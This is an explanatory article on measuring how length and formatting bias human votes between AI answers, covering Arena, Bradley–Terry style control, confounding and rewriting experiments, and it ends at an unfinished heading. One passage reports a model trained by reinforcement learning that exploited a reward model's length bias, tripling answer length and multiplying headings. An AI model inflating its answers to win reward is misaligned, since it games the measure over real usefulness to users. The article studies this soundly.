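# Estimating how much length and formatting change human preferences between AI answers

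## Preference labels and why longer, formatted answers tend to win

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Many requests, such as those for advice, an explanation or a draft letter, have no single correct answer. Researchers therefore often judge the replies by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and recording which one the person picks. This record is called a preference label. Researchers use these labels to rank models, and developers use them to train models.

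In many sets of preference labels, longer answers win more often than shorter ones, and answers with headings, bold text and lists win more often than plain ones. It is much less clear how far length and formatting cause those wins, because longer answers often contain more information.

### How people cast the votes

The best-known source of preference labels is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, until January 2026, when Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one, calling a tie, or choosing "both are bad". Each voter decides what "better" means, and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024)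 explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to follow one grading scheme.

People's choices between two answers also seem to change less over time than their judgments of a single answer. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) followed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when people cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

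Arena, not the visitor, picks the two models for any vote that counts. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every public model typically has the same chance of appearing, with some adjustments, and the ranking calculation reweights the votes to make up for uneven draws. Arena does not randomize an answer's length or formatting, which come from the model and the prompt.

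In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) report the votes in 128,317 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025: 34% for the left answer, 35% for the right, 17% ties and 15% "both bad". They count a tie as half a win for each side. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) instead drop ties from their study of Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Arena, which leaves them 137,293 decisive votes.

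Developers also pay people for labels. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each of more than 40,000 pairs of answers. They chose among six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked neither answer as valid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Unlike Arena's visitors, they had instructions to check whether an answer was correct and complete and to flag repetition and irrelevant material.

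### From votes to strengths

The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each language model a single number, its strength, written β. The chance that model A beats model B then depends on the difference of their strengths through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

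Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The predictions depend only on differences between strengths, so adding 5 to every strength changes none of them. Differences also add up, which lets the method rank AI models that were never compared directly. If A's strength is 0.4 above B's, and B's is 0.6 above C's, then A's is 1.0 above C's.

Strength is measured in logits, which leaderboards usually rescale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning.

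| Difference in logits | Odds of winning | Win rate | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.4 | 1.49 to 1 | 60% | 69 |
| 1.0 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% | 174 |

A tenth of a logit is therefore an edge too small for a single voter to notice, and a full logit is a large advantage. A given change in logits moves the win rate most when the two sides are evenly matched. Adding 0.4 logits raises a 50% chance of winning to 60%, but a 90% chance only to 93%.

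### Style attributes

A style attribute is a feature of presentation that a program can count. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) used four: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Chatbots typically produce the last three in Markdown, a notation that marks formatting with symbols, such as two asterisks on each side of a bold word. Fradkin and colleagues use thirteen attributes, including tables, emoji and links.

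In their Arena sample, the average answer had 800 tokens, 13 bold spans and about two headers. A tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer, and another tenth had 1,700 or more. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that longer answers also tend to contain more lists and more bold text.

Counting tokens is easy and gives a result no one can dispute, but the count is the same whether the tokens repeat a point or make a new one.

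### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asks whether honey needs to go in the fridge, and three models reply.

| Answer | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Terse | No. Keep it in a closed jar at room temperature. | 10 |
| Padded | Many people wonder how best to store honey. The short answer is **no**: honey does not need to go in the fridge. Simply keep it in a closed jar at room temperature. In summary, there is no need to refrigerate your honey. | 42 |
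| Fuller | No. Keep it in a closed jar at room temperature, because it crystallises sooner in the fridge. If it has already crystallised, stand the jar in warm water until it is clear again. Do not give honey to a baby under one. | 42 |

One voter prefers the padded answer to the terse one. Both give the same advice, so the extra words, the bold "no" or the chattier tone must have tipped the choice. Another voter prefers the fuller answer to the terse one. Length may have impressed this voter too, or the voter may have had a use for the added information about crystallised honey or babies.

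In both votes, a 42-word answer beat a 10-word one, and the counts differ only by one bold word. A tally of how often the longer answer wins includes both votes as the same result, although length had much to do with the outcome only in the first.

Real votes are also harder to interpret because some ways of writing make an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues give the example of a model writing out its steps on a reasoning question, which lengthens the answer and may also improve it. If it does, a voter who checks the answers and picks the correct one will keep choosing the longer one, even with no preference for length.

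This is why raw figures for how often longer answers win are hard to interpret and vary so much. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same starting point, then asked people to compare the results without knowing which was which. The longer answer won 72% of about a thousand decisive votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a much weaker pattern for Chatbot Arena, where a language model instructed to favour the longer answer matched 57.1% of the human labels.

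Part of that gap probably comes from the models in the pool. One of the ten agent-trained models had a median answer of 61 tokens, and it scored 207 points below the study's reference model even after adjusting for length and formatting. When a model like that loses, the winning answer is nearly always longer, whatever the voter's reason for choosing it.

### Why the size of the effect matters

A developer can push a model up the rankings by making it wordier if length and formatting win votes by themselves. But if they win votes mostly because longer answers contain more, correcting for length will penalize models for being thorough. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French ranking for length, formatting and several features of language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the reference model led the best agent-trained model 1,182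 to 1,161 on the raw votes. After adjustment for length and formatting, their scores were 1,095 and 1,094.

Preference labels also affect training, because developers often use them to build a reward model, a program that scores an answer to a given prompt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual method, which again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two models. The developer then trains a language model by reinforcement learning, having it write many answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. If people chose longer answers, for whatever reason, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and the language model can learn to write them.

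In Wang and colleagues' English-language labels, the preferred answer was modestly longer, by an average of 8.7% for general questions, 10.6% for science and 19.4% for programming. In their multilingual labels, it was only 3.6% longer. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and tested both on pairs in which one answer was correct and the other contained a planted error. When both answers were concise, the English reward model scored the correct one higher in 84.6% of pairs, but this fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was the verbose one. For the multilingual reward model, it fell from 84.7% to 78.3%.

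Wang and colleagues then used each reward model to train Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and measured the trained models' answers to the 500 prompts in the Arena Hard test.

| Average per answer | Before training | After training with the English reward model | After training with the multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 |
| Headings | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
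| Bold markers | 5.5 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| List items | 10.2 | 23.7 | 8.4 |

After reinforcement learning with the English reward model, answers more than tripled in length and the number of headings rose fifteenfold. Results were similar in two other tests, where answers became 247% and 279% longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning exploited the labels' bias towards longer answers and pushed it well beyond anything in the reward model's training data.

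The comparison between the two reward models is only suggestive, since they also differ in language, number of labels and the company that recruited the annotators. The results for headings do favour the explanation. In the multilingual labels, preferred answers had 0.33 headings on average against 0.09 for the others, the widest relative gap in any part of the collection. Headings were also the only attribute that clearly increased when the multilingual reward model did the scoring.

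It is still unclear whether the long answers were worse. Training with the English reward model also raised the model's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, but another language model judged those answers, and length may sway such judges too. When asked for a folk tune in a text notation for music, the trained model added an introduction to the notation, ways to play the tune back and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues think a beginner might welcome the additions and that a reader who doesn't need them can skip them.

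Researchers have tried to estimate the effect of length and formatting in two ways. The first, called style control, uses existing votes. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry regression, which then estimates a weight for each style attribute alongside the models' strengths. The second is an experiment in which researchers rewrite an answer to change its style, keep the rest as close to the original as possible, and ask people to choose again.

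## What "the effect of style" can mean, and what would identify it

Saying that length won a vote means that the same person would have chosen the other answer if the winning one had been shorter. Statisticians express such claims with potential outcomes, the results that would follow under each of several conditions, only one of which ever happens. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses potential outcomes to study reward models. It writes Y(1) for an answer that has some attribute, such as a list or a certain length, and Y(0) for the same answer without it. The effect of the attribute is the difference in preference between the two versions. But if a chatbot wrote 42 words about honey, there is no 10-word version of that answer for anyone to have judged.

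The Bradley–Terry model supplies a scale for the difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, assume that a person would attach some reward R to any answer, whether or not they ever see it, and these rewards take the place of the models' strengths. For one person and one prompt x, the effect of an attribute in logits is therefore

$$R(x, Y(1)) - R(x, Y(0))$$

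The phrase "the same answer without it" is harder to apply to length than to bold text. A program can remove the asterisks from a bold word without changing any words, but nobody can cut an answer from 42 words to 10 that way. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) uses the term codebook function for any rule that reduces a text to a simpler measure. Counting words is such a rule, and many different answers about honey have 42 of them. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) calls a feature of this kind a latent treatment, meaning that a researcher can change it only by changing the text, which may change other things too. "The effect of length" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what else is allowed to change.

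### Three different quantities

Suppose a developer tells the model that wrote the terse honey answer to write about 40 words. The model adds the points about crystallised honey and babies, producing the fuller answer. The change in preference from the terse answer to the fuller one is the total effect of the extra length, which includes the effect of the added content.

Now suppose an editor expands the terse answer to the same length without adding any advice, producing the padded answer. Ignoring the padded answer's one bold word, the change in preference from terse to padded is the content-fixed effect. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) defines a general version called the isolated causal effect. This is the effect of an attribute averaged over many variations of the rest of the text, with the same mix of variations whether the attribute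 is present or absent. The paper contrasts it with the natural causal effect, which also includes the effect of whatever usually accompanies the attribute. The natural effect is broader than the total effect because it includes every merit that tends to go with length, even those that the extra length did not produce.

A leaderboard needs a different quantity, which is how often one model would beat another if their answers did not differ in style. Huang and colleagues define a lead in their style-adjusted ranking this way. Such a lead describes two models, and it could be large even if voters did not care about length at all.

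These three estimands (the exact quantities a researcher wants to estimate) can differ even in sign. For example, voters might value the extra advice but find padding mildly annoying. Compared with the terse answer, they might rate the padded answer 0.2 logits lower on average and the fuller answer 0.6 logits higher.

| Estimand | Comparison | Logits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of length | Fuller answer against terse | +0.6 | 65% |
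| Content-fixed effect of length | Padded answer against terse | −0.2 | 45% |
| Difference between models at equal length | Padding model against fuller model | −0.8 | 31% |

These voters prefer a longer answer when the model can add content, but a shorter one when the content is fixed. A developer deciding how long answers should be needs the total effect. Someone who suspects that voters favor length itself needs the content-fixed effect, which in this case would show that they don't. The model that adds padding is also much weaker than the one that adds information, although their word counts are identical.

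The size of an effect also depends on which answers a researcher starts from. Reber and colleagues distinguish the effect of removing an attribute from answers that have it from the effect of adding it to answers that lack it, and they warn that the two can differ substantially. They probably do for length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar sketch a model in which each task has an ideal degree of conciseness, higher for a summary than for creative writing, and reward depends on the squared distance from that ideal. Adding 50 words would then help a story that is too short and hurt one that is already too long. The average effect across such stories could be close to zero even if most of the individual effects are large.

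### Confounders and mediators

Length and quality can be correlated in real votes for two reasons. A model with more knowledge of honey may write longer answers and may also win votes because its facts are right. Its knowledge is then a confounder, a common cause of length and votes that makes length appear to win more votes than it does. Extra length also makes room for information that voters want, and that information is a mediator, a step on the path from length to votes.

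What a researcher should hold equal depends on which of these is at work and on the estimand.

| What goes with length | Example | For the total effect | For the content-fixed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | A model's knowledge makes its answers both longer and more often correct | Hold it equal | Hold it equal |
| Mediator | A longer answer has room for more information | Let it vary | Hold it equal |

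Fong and Grimmer advise researchers not to adjust for consequences of the treatment. In their example, a study of negative campaign advertisements, an advertisement's tone follows from its being negative, so holding tone equal would remove part of the effect the study set out to measure. Likewise, a regression must let information vary to estimate the total effect of length, and hold it equal to estimate the content-fixed effect.

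Reading the finished answer does little to separate the two. The advice about babies may be there because the model had more information, or because someone asked for 40 words and the answer needed more content to reach that length. A quality score based on the text, such as the number of correct facts, mixes both.

Voters can introduce confounding too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people who write their own prompts also influence which kinds of answer they judge. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive detailed answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people would. Arena's design limits this problem because both answers in a vote respond to the same prompt from the same person, whose tastes cannot explain why one answer is longer than the other. But prompts that draw answers of very different lengths have the most influence on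 a style coefficient, and the people who write those prompts may care about length more or less than everyone else, so the estimate may not represent voters as a whole.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, include the mediator in their model of preference. They assume an answer's quality is the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers merits that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which generally grows with length. They measure it as conditional entropy, roughly how much the text adds to what the prompt already determines.

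To test the idea, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Pasting the same answer three times over tripled its length without changing its information mass, and the longer version won less than half the time. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be detailed had more information mass than the originals and beat them, while concise answers had less and lost. People also judged some of these pairs, and preferred the detailed answer to the original in 61.6% of comparisons and the concise one in 10.8%. When the researchers replaced the original with an answer in the same 200-word length band as the altered one, these figures moved closer to 50%, at 56.0% and 29.6%.

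Hu and colleagues conclude that length influences preference mainly through information mass. The tripled answers show that extra words alone are not enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer. But ordinary padding doesn't repeat a whole text three times, and the repetition itself may have made GPT-4 less likely to prefer those answers. The human figures are closer to a total effect, because an instruction to be detailed changes length and information together. Matching the lengths doesn't separate the two either, because it also brings the amounts of information closer. How people would react to the same information in more words is still unknown.

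### What a regression needs

Data and assumptions identify an estimand if, under those assumptions, unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. A regression on votes compares different answers, usually from different models, so interpreting a style coefficient as an effect of style requires strong assumptions.

The most demanding assumption is that the regression leaves out no quality that is correlated with style. Fong and Grimmer show that random assignment does not guarantee this. When Arena draws models at random, the people who see one model's answers resemble the people who see another's, but long answers may still differ from short ones in ways other than length. Comparing long and short answers directly isolates the effect of length only if the unmeasured features of the text are unrelated to length or don't influence the vote.

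Fong and Grimmer illustrate the danger with invented figures for campaign advertisements. In their example, negativity lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, while discussing policy raises it. Only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, against two thirds of the others. A researcher who assigns the advertisements at random and compares average turnout finds a drop of 10.7 points, because the difference also includes the effect of less policy content.

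The Bradley–Terry regression gives each language model its own coefficient, which controls for differences in average quality between models but not for the much larger differences between answers from the same model. In the Arena sample of Fradkin and colleagues, where another language model scored each answer for accuracy, differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores.

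The regression must also have the right functional form. A single coefficient for length is correct only if each step in length adds the same number of logits, whatever the prompt and however long the answers already are. If people like long stories and short summaries, that coefficient blends a positive effect with a negative one, and it will change whenever the mix of prompts does.

Finally, the data must include enough comparisons in which style differs while quality stays about the same, a condition called overlap. If every longer answer were also the more accurate one, no regression could separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy. Measuring quality more fully also makes overlap harder to achieve. As a researcher describes the rest of an answer more completely, that description predicts the answer's length more closely, and fewer answers match in everything else but differ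 in length. At the extreme, as Fong and Grimmer note, nobody can hold an entire text constant and vary one of its features.

Lin and colleagues call this a trade-off between fidelity and overlap, and they derive a limit on the bias that comes from an incomplete description:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

Here σ is the typical error when the researcher predicts the outcome from the attribute and the description, so it shrinks as the description improves. ν grows as overlap gets worse. The two C's are the researcher's assumptions about how much the missing features would add, respectively, to the prediction of the outcome and to the weights that make texts with and without the attribute comparable.

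One test of the method used Amazon reviews with artificial outcomes, so the true effects were known. The estimates came closer to the truth as the number of word categories describing the rest of the review increased from two to nine. A harder test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, for which a clinical trial supplied the true difference. For every description of the posts tested, the 95% confidence interval contained both the true effect and zero. Careful adjustment can thus remove much of the bias and still leave an estimate too imprecise to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

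### How unmeasured quality biases a style coefficient

A short derivation shows what happens when a regression leaves quality out. Take votes between two equally strong models, A and B. Let s be the difference in style between their answers and q the difference in quality, each measured as A minus B. Suppose the log-odds that A wins are

$$\gamma s + \delta q$$

where γ is the content-fixed effect of one unit of style and δ is the effect of one unit of quality. Suppose also that the more styled answer tends to be the better one, so that

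$$q = \lambda s + u$$

where λ is the slope of quality on style and u is the part of quality that has nothing to do with style. Putting the second expression into the first gives

$$(\gamma + \delta\lambda)\,s + \delta u$$

A regression that includes s but not q therefore estimates a style coefficient of about γ + δλ, where δλ is omitted-variable bias. This formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. If the regression also includes model coefficients, λ is the slope after accounting for each model's average.

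Say the true effect of one unit of length is 0.2 logits, the quality coefficient is 0.8 and the slope is 0.5. The regression then gives

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

By this estimate, an answer one unit longer than its rival should win 65% of the time. In an experiment that lengthened answers and kept their content fixed, the longer version would win 55% of the time. The two studies would disagree even if both were free of mistakes and included millions of votes, because more votes would only make the regression's estimate of 0.6 more precise.

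Whether 0.6 is the wrong number depends on the question and on where the slope of 0.5 comes from. If the slope exists entirely because extra length makes room for information, 0.6 is the total effect. But suppose only 0.2 of the slope comes from this, and the other 0.3 comes from answers that are longer because the model had more information to include. The total effect is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 logits, or a 59% win rate, and the regression matches neither estimand.

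The bias can also hide an effect. If longer answers in some collection are slightly worse, with a slope of −0.25, the regression gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and length appears to have no effect.

An error in the style coefficient carries over to the ranking. Suppose one model's answers are typically one unit longer than its rival's, and the coefficient is 0.6 but the effect of length with content held fixed is only 0.2. The adjustment then takes 0.6 logits off the model's lead instead of 0.2. The extra 0.4 logits, about 69 leaderboard points, penalize the model for quality that came with the length.

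### What a rewriting experiment needs

A rewriting experiment creates the missing version of an answer instead of looking for similar answers. Both versions start from the same text, so the original model's knowledge cannot explain why people prefer one of them. However, the experiment assumes that the rewrite changes the target attribute and nothing else that voters care about.

Rewrites by language models often break this assumption. Reber and colleagues found that when they asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos as well. A vote for the rewrite may then reflect its better spelling. They reduce this problem by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite.

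Editing a text by hand can also change features other than the one being studied. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments that used texts as treatments, published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. In 66% of them, the feature of interest might have changed together with some other feature, a problem they call aliasing. In 97%, each condition used just one text, so the results might apply only to those texts. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many different texts per condition, which are easy to produce when a language model does the rewriting.

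Checking that the measured attribute has changed as intended is not enough. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018 preprint) imagine two descriptions of a political candidate. Both include military service, but only one includes a dishonourable discharge. The two would fall into the same category under a codebook that covers only military service, though voters would hardly react to them in the same way. Similarly, word count alone would not distinguish the padded honey answer from the fuller one.

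The instruction to the rewriter also defines the treatment. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a more helpful answer manipulates a different attribute than asking for an answer made more helpful by adding relevant information or clarification. For length, simply asking for a longer answer lets the rewriter add new facts, so the experiment will measure something near the total effect. Asking for a longer answer with no new information is meant to isolate the content-fixed effect. Two experiments on "length" that differ in this way could correctly find effects of opposite sign, as in the honey example.

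Some attributes are easier to isolate than others. An editor can remove bold type without changing a word. Turning a paragraph into a numbered list is harder to separate from content, because the numbers may make the order of the steps clearer. No one can fit all the advice in the fuller honey answer into ten words, so the effect of length with content held fixed is defined only over the range of lengths at which a writer can express the same content.

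The two approaches can also be combined. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) have a language model generate the texts that people judge, then use the model's internal representation of each text to adjust for its other features. The researcher does not have to list those features in advance, but the adjustment still needs overlap.

### Logistic coefficients shift even without confounding

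Estimates of the style effect can also differ for a purely mathematical reason. In a logistic regression, adding a variable that helps to predict the vote can change the style coefficient even if the variable is unrelated to style, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. In a linear regression, adding a variable unrelated to style leaves the style coefficient the same on average.

*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) contains a small medical example that works equally well for votes. Using its figures, suppose 20 formatted and 20 plain answers each face the same rival, and half of each group are accurate.

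| Answers | Formatted: wins–losses | Plain: wins–losses | Odds ratio | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 9–1 | 5–5 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Inaccurate | 5–5 | 1–9 | 9 | 2.2 |
| All | 14–6 | 6–14 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Formatted answers are accurate exactly as often as plain ones, so accuracy cannot be a confounder. Yet adding accuracy to the regression raises the coefficient for formatting from 1.7 to 2.2. Both coefficients are correct. Formatting multiplies the odds of winning by 5.4 across the whole pool and by 9 among answers of equal accuracy. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, treat these as two different estimands. In their example of a randomized treatment, the odds ratio is 10 when another variable is held fixed and about 1.6 when it is not.

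Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, explain the shift as a change of scale. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the unexplained part of the outcome at 3.29. When a new variable explains more of the outcome, the total variance has to grow, and the other coefficients grow with it.

This matters because researchers often add a suspected confounder and take the change in the coefficient as the amount of bias they have removed. Suppose longer answers tend to be more accurate, and this inflates a positive length coefficient. Adding accuracy to the regression lowers the coefficient by removing that bias but also raises it by changing the scale, so the observed drop understates the bias.

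Win rates avoid the problem. In the table, formatting raises the win rate by the same 40 percentage points among accurate answers, among inaccurate answers and in the whole pool. A fair comparison of a regression with an experiment should therefore first convert the regression's coefficients into average win rates.

For small effects, non-collapsibility is a minor concern next to confounding. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains that non-collapsibility pulls an estimate towards zero but never past it, and that a large shift requires both a strong effect and large differences in risk between groups. Confounding can easily reverse the sign. In the earlier example, suppose the unmeasured part of quality adds one logit to A's chances in half the votes and subtracts one in the other half. A content-fixed effect of 0.2 logits then shrinks to 0.16 in the pooled votes, which lowers the win rate from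 55% to 54%. The bias from quality correlated with length was 0.4 logits, about ten times this reduction of 0.04.

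## Regression on Arena votes and the style-controlled rankings

In August 2024, Li and colleagues added length and formatting to the regression that ranks models on Chatbot Arena. They wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. The original version of their post, *Does style matter?*, contains the numerical results. It appeared on the blog of LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena before it became a company.

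Style control adjusts people's votes by adding suspected influences to a regression, as statisticians routinely do. LMSYS cites a recent precedent, length-controlled AlpacaEval, in which Dubois and colleagues adjusted an AI judge's verdicts for the length of the answers.

### One regression for models and style

The ordinary Arena ranking is a logistic regression on a table with one row per vote and one column per language model. Each row has 1 in the left model's column, −1 in the right model's column, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the list of strengths gives the left model's strength minus the right model's, which is the difference used in the Bradley–Terry formula.

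Style control adds one column for each style attribute. Here are three invented votes among models A, B and C, with length as the only attribute.

| Left answer | Right answer | A | B | C | Length difference | Left won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 600 tokens | B, 400 tokens | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| C, 150 tokens | A, 450 tokens | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| B, 300 tokens | C, 200 tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0 |

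Write x for the model columns of a row, z for its style columns, β for the model coefficients and γ for the style coefficients. The chance that the left answer wins is then

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x^\top\beta + z^\top\gamma)}}$$

The regression estimates β and γ together. A's win in the first row could mean that A is strong, that voters like longer answers, or both, and estimating how much each matters requires the rest of the votes.

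A model's lead over a rival after style control is roughly its original lead minus γ times the average style difference between their answers.

### Measuring a difference in length

LMSYS starts from the difference in length divided by the sum:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the size of this fraction is 20/1,020, or 0.02. For answers of 20 and 40 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but LMSYS treats the first pair as roughly equal in length and the second as very different.

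The fraction depends only on the ratio of the lengths. An answer twice as long as its rival gets 0.33, one three times as long gets 0.50, and no answer can get more than 1. The regression therefore assumes that going from 20 tokens to 40 is worth as many logits as going from 500 to 1,000. Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the standard deviation were 400 tokens, a 20-token gap would count as 0.05 whether the answers were long or short.

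LMSYS uses the same fraction for formatting. If one answer has no headers, the fraction is 1, its maximum, whether the other has one header or twenty. Ten headers against five gives only 0.33. The header coefficient therefore depends heavily on whether an answer has any headers. When neither answer has headers, the fraction is 0/0, so the calculation needs a separate rule.

LMSYS then applies a step to the fraction that it labels "normalize" but does not define. The usual choice would be to divide by the standard deviation, so that a coefficient gives the change in logits per standard deviation. Without a definition, the published coefficients show which attributes matter more but can't be converted into win rates. For example, LMSYS reports a length coefficient of 0.249. If that applies to the raw fraction, doubling an answer's length adds 0.08 logits and turns an even chance of winning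 into 52%. If LMSYS divided by the standard deviation, and that was 0.3, doubling adds 0.28 logits and gives 57%.

### The August 2024 results

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four style attributes, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Attributes included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
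| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Leaving it out more than tripled the coefficient for lists, from 0.031 to 0.111, whereas leaving out formatting raised the length coefficient by only 7%. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the coefficient for lists partly reflects length.

This is omitted-variable bias, but the omitted variable, length, can be measured. The list coefficient rose by 0.080 when length was left out, and dividing that by the length coefficient of 0.249 gives a slope of about 0.32. This means that when one answer leads by one unit in lists and the other formatting is equal, it also tends to be about a third of a unit longer. Unmeasured quality could inflate the length coefficient in the same way, but LMSYS had no measure of quality to include in the regression, so the table can't be used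 to estimate by how much.

The adjustment moved some models a long way.

| Model | No style control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

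ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in every version. On prompts Arena classed as hard, the changes were similar: GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to tie for 1st.

Claude 3 Opus rose two places after adjustment for length and eight after adjustment for formatting, although length has the larger coefficient. A model's shift also depends on how much its answers differ from its rivals' in length and formatting, so one with answers of ordinary length but little formatting would gain mostly from the formatting adjustment. The formatting coefficients are also larger when the regression omits length, because they then include part of its effect. With both in the regression, Claude 3 Opus ranked 10th.

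The leaderboard allowed ties at the time. Its code on Hugging Face defined a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose 95% confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Grok-2-mini's fall from 6th to 18th therefore means that the number of models with intervals entirely above its own rose from five to 17. Ties also explain why Li and colleagues could describe Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially even though its overall rank stayed at 6. Three of the models that had shared sixth place with it dropped to 9th, 11th and 18th.

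Today Arena gives each model a unique rank and shows the uncertainty as a rank spread, the best and worst positions compatible with the confidence intervals. In one table from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top model had 179 votes and a spread from 1st to 38th. In a ranking like that, a tiny change in scores could move a model several places, so the rank changes from 2024 don't show how many places style control would move a model now.

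### Emoji and tone

Eight months later, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, ignoring the user's messages and how cheerful or grim the subject was. They then fitted the regression with all the attributes, and again with only emoji and tone.

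| Attribute | All attributes | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

The length coefficient is close to the 2024 value of 0.249, although the pool of models had changed and the regression included more attributes. The association between length and votes therefore looks stable, but it may not be causal, since a bias from better answers being longer could be just as stable.

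Friendlier answers did better, but part of their advantage was associated with length and formatting. The gap between the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone fell by more than a third, from 0.088 to 0.054, when the regression included these attributes. Emoji had almost no association with votes in either regression.

Chen and colleagues also report unadjusted win rates, where the differences look much bigger. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this figure compares different models on different prompts, so it includes the effect of whatever else the cheerful models did well. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, and beat negative ones 65% to 35%. Chen and colleagues suspect that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user asks for abuse. If so, the near-zero coefficient for a very negative tone averages over people who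 asked for abuse and people who did not.

With tone and emoji in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

### Votes from Scale AI's users

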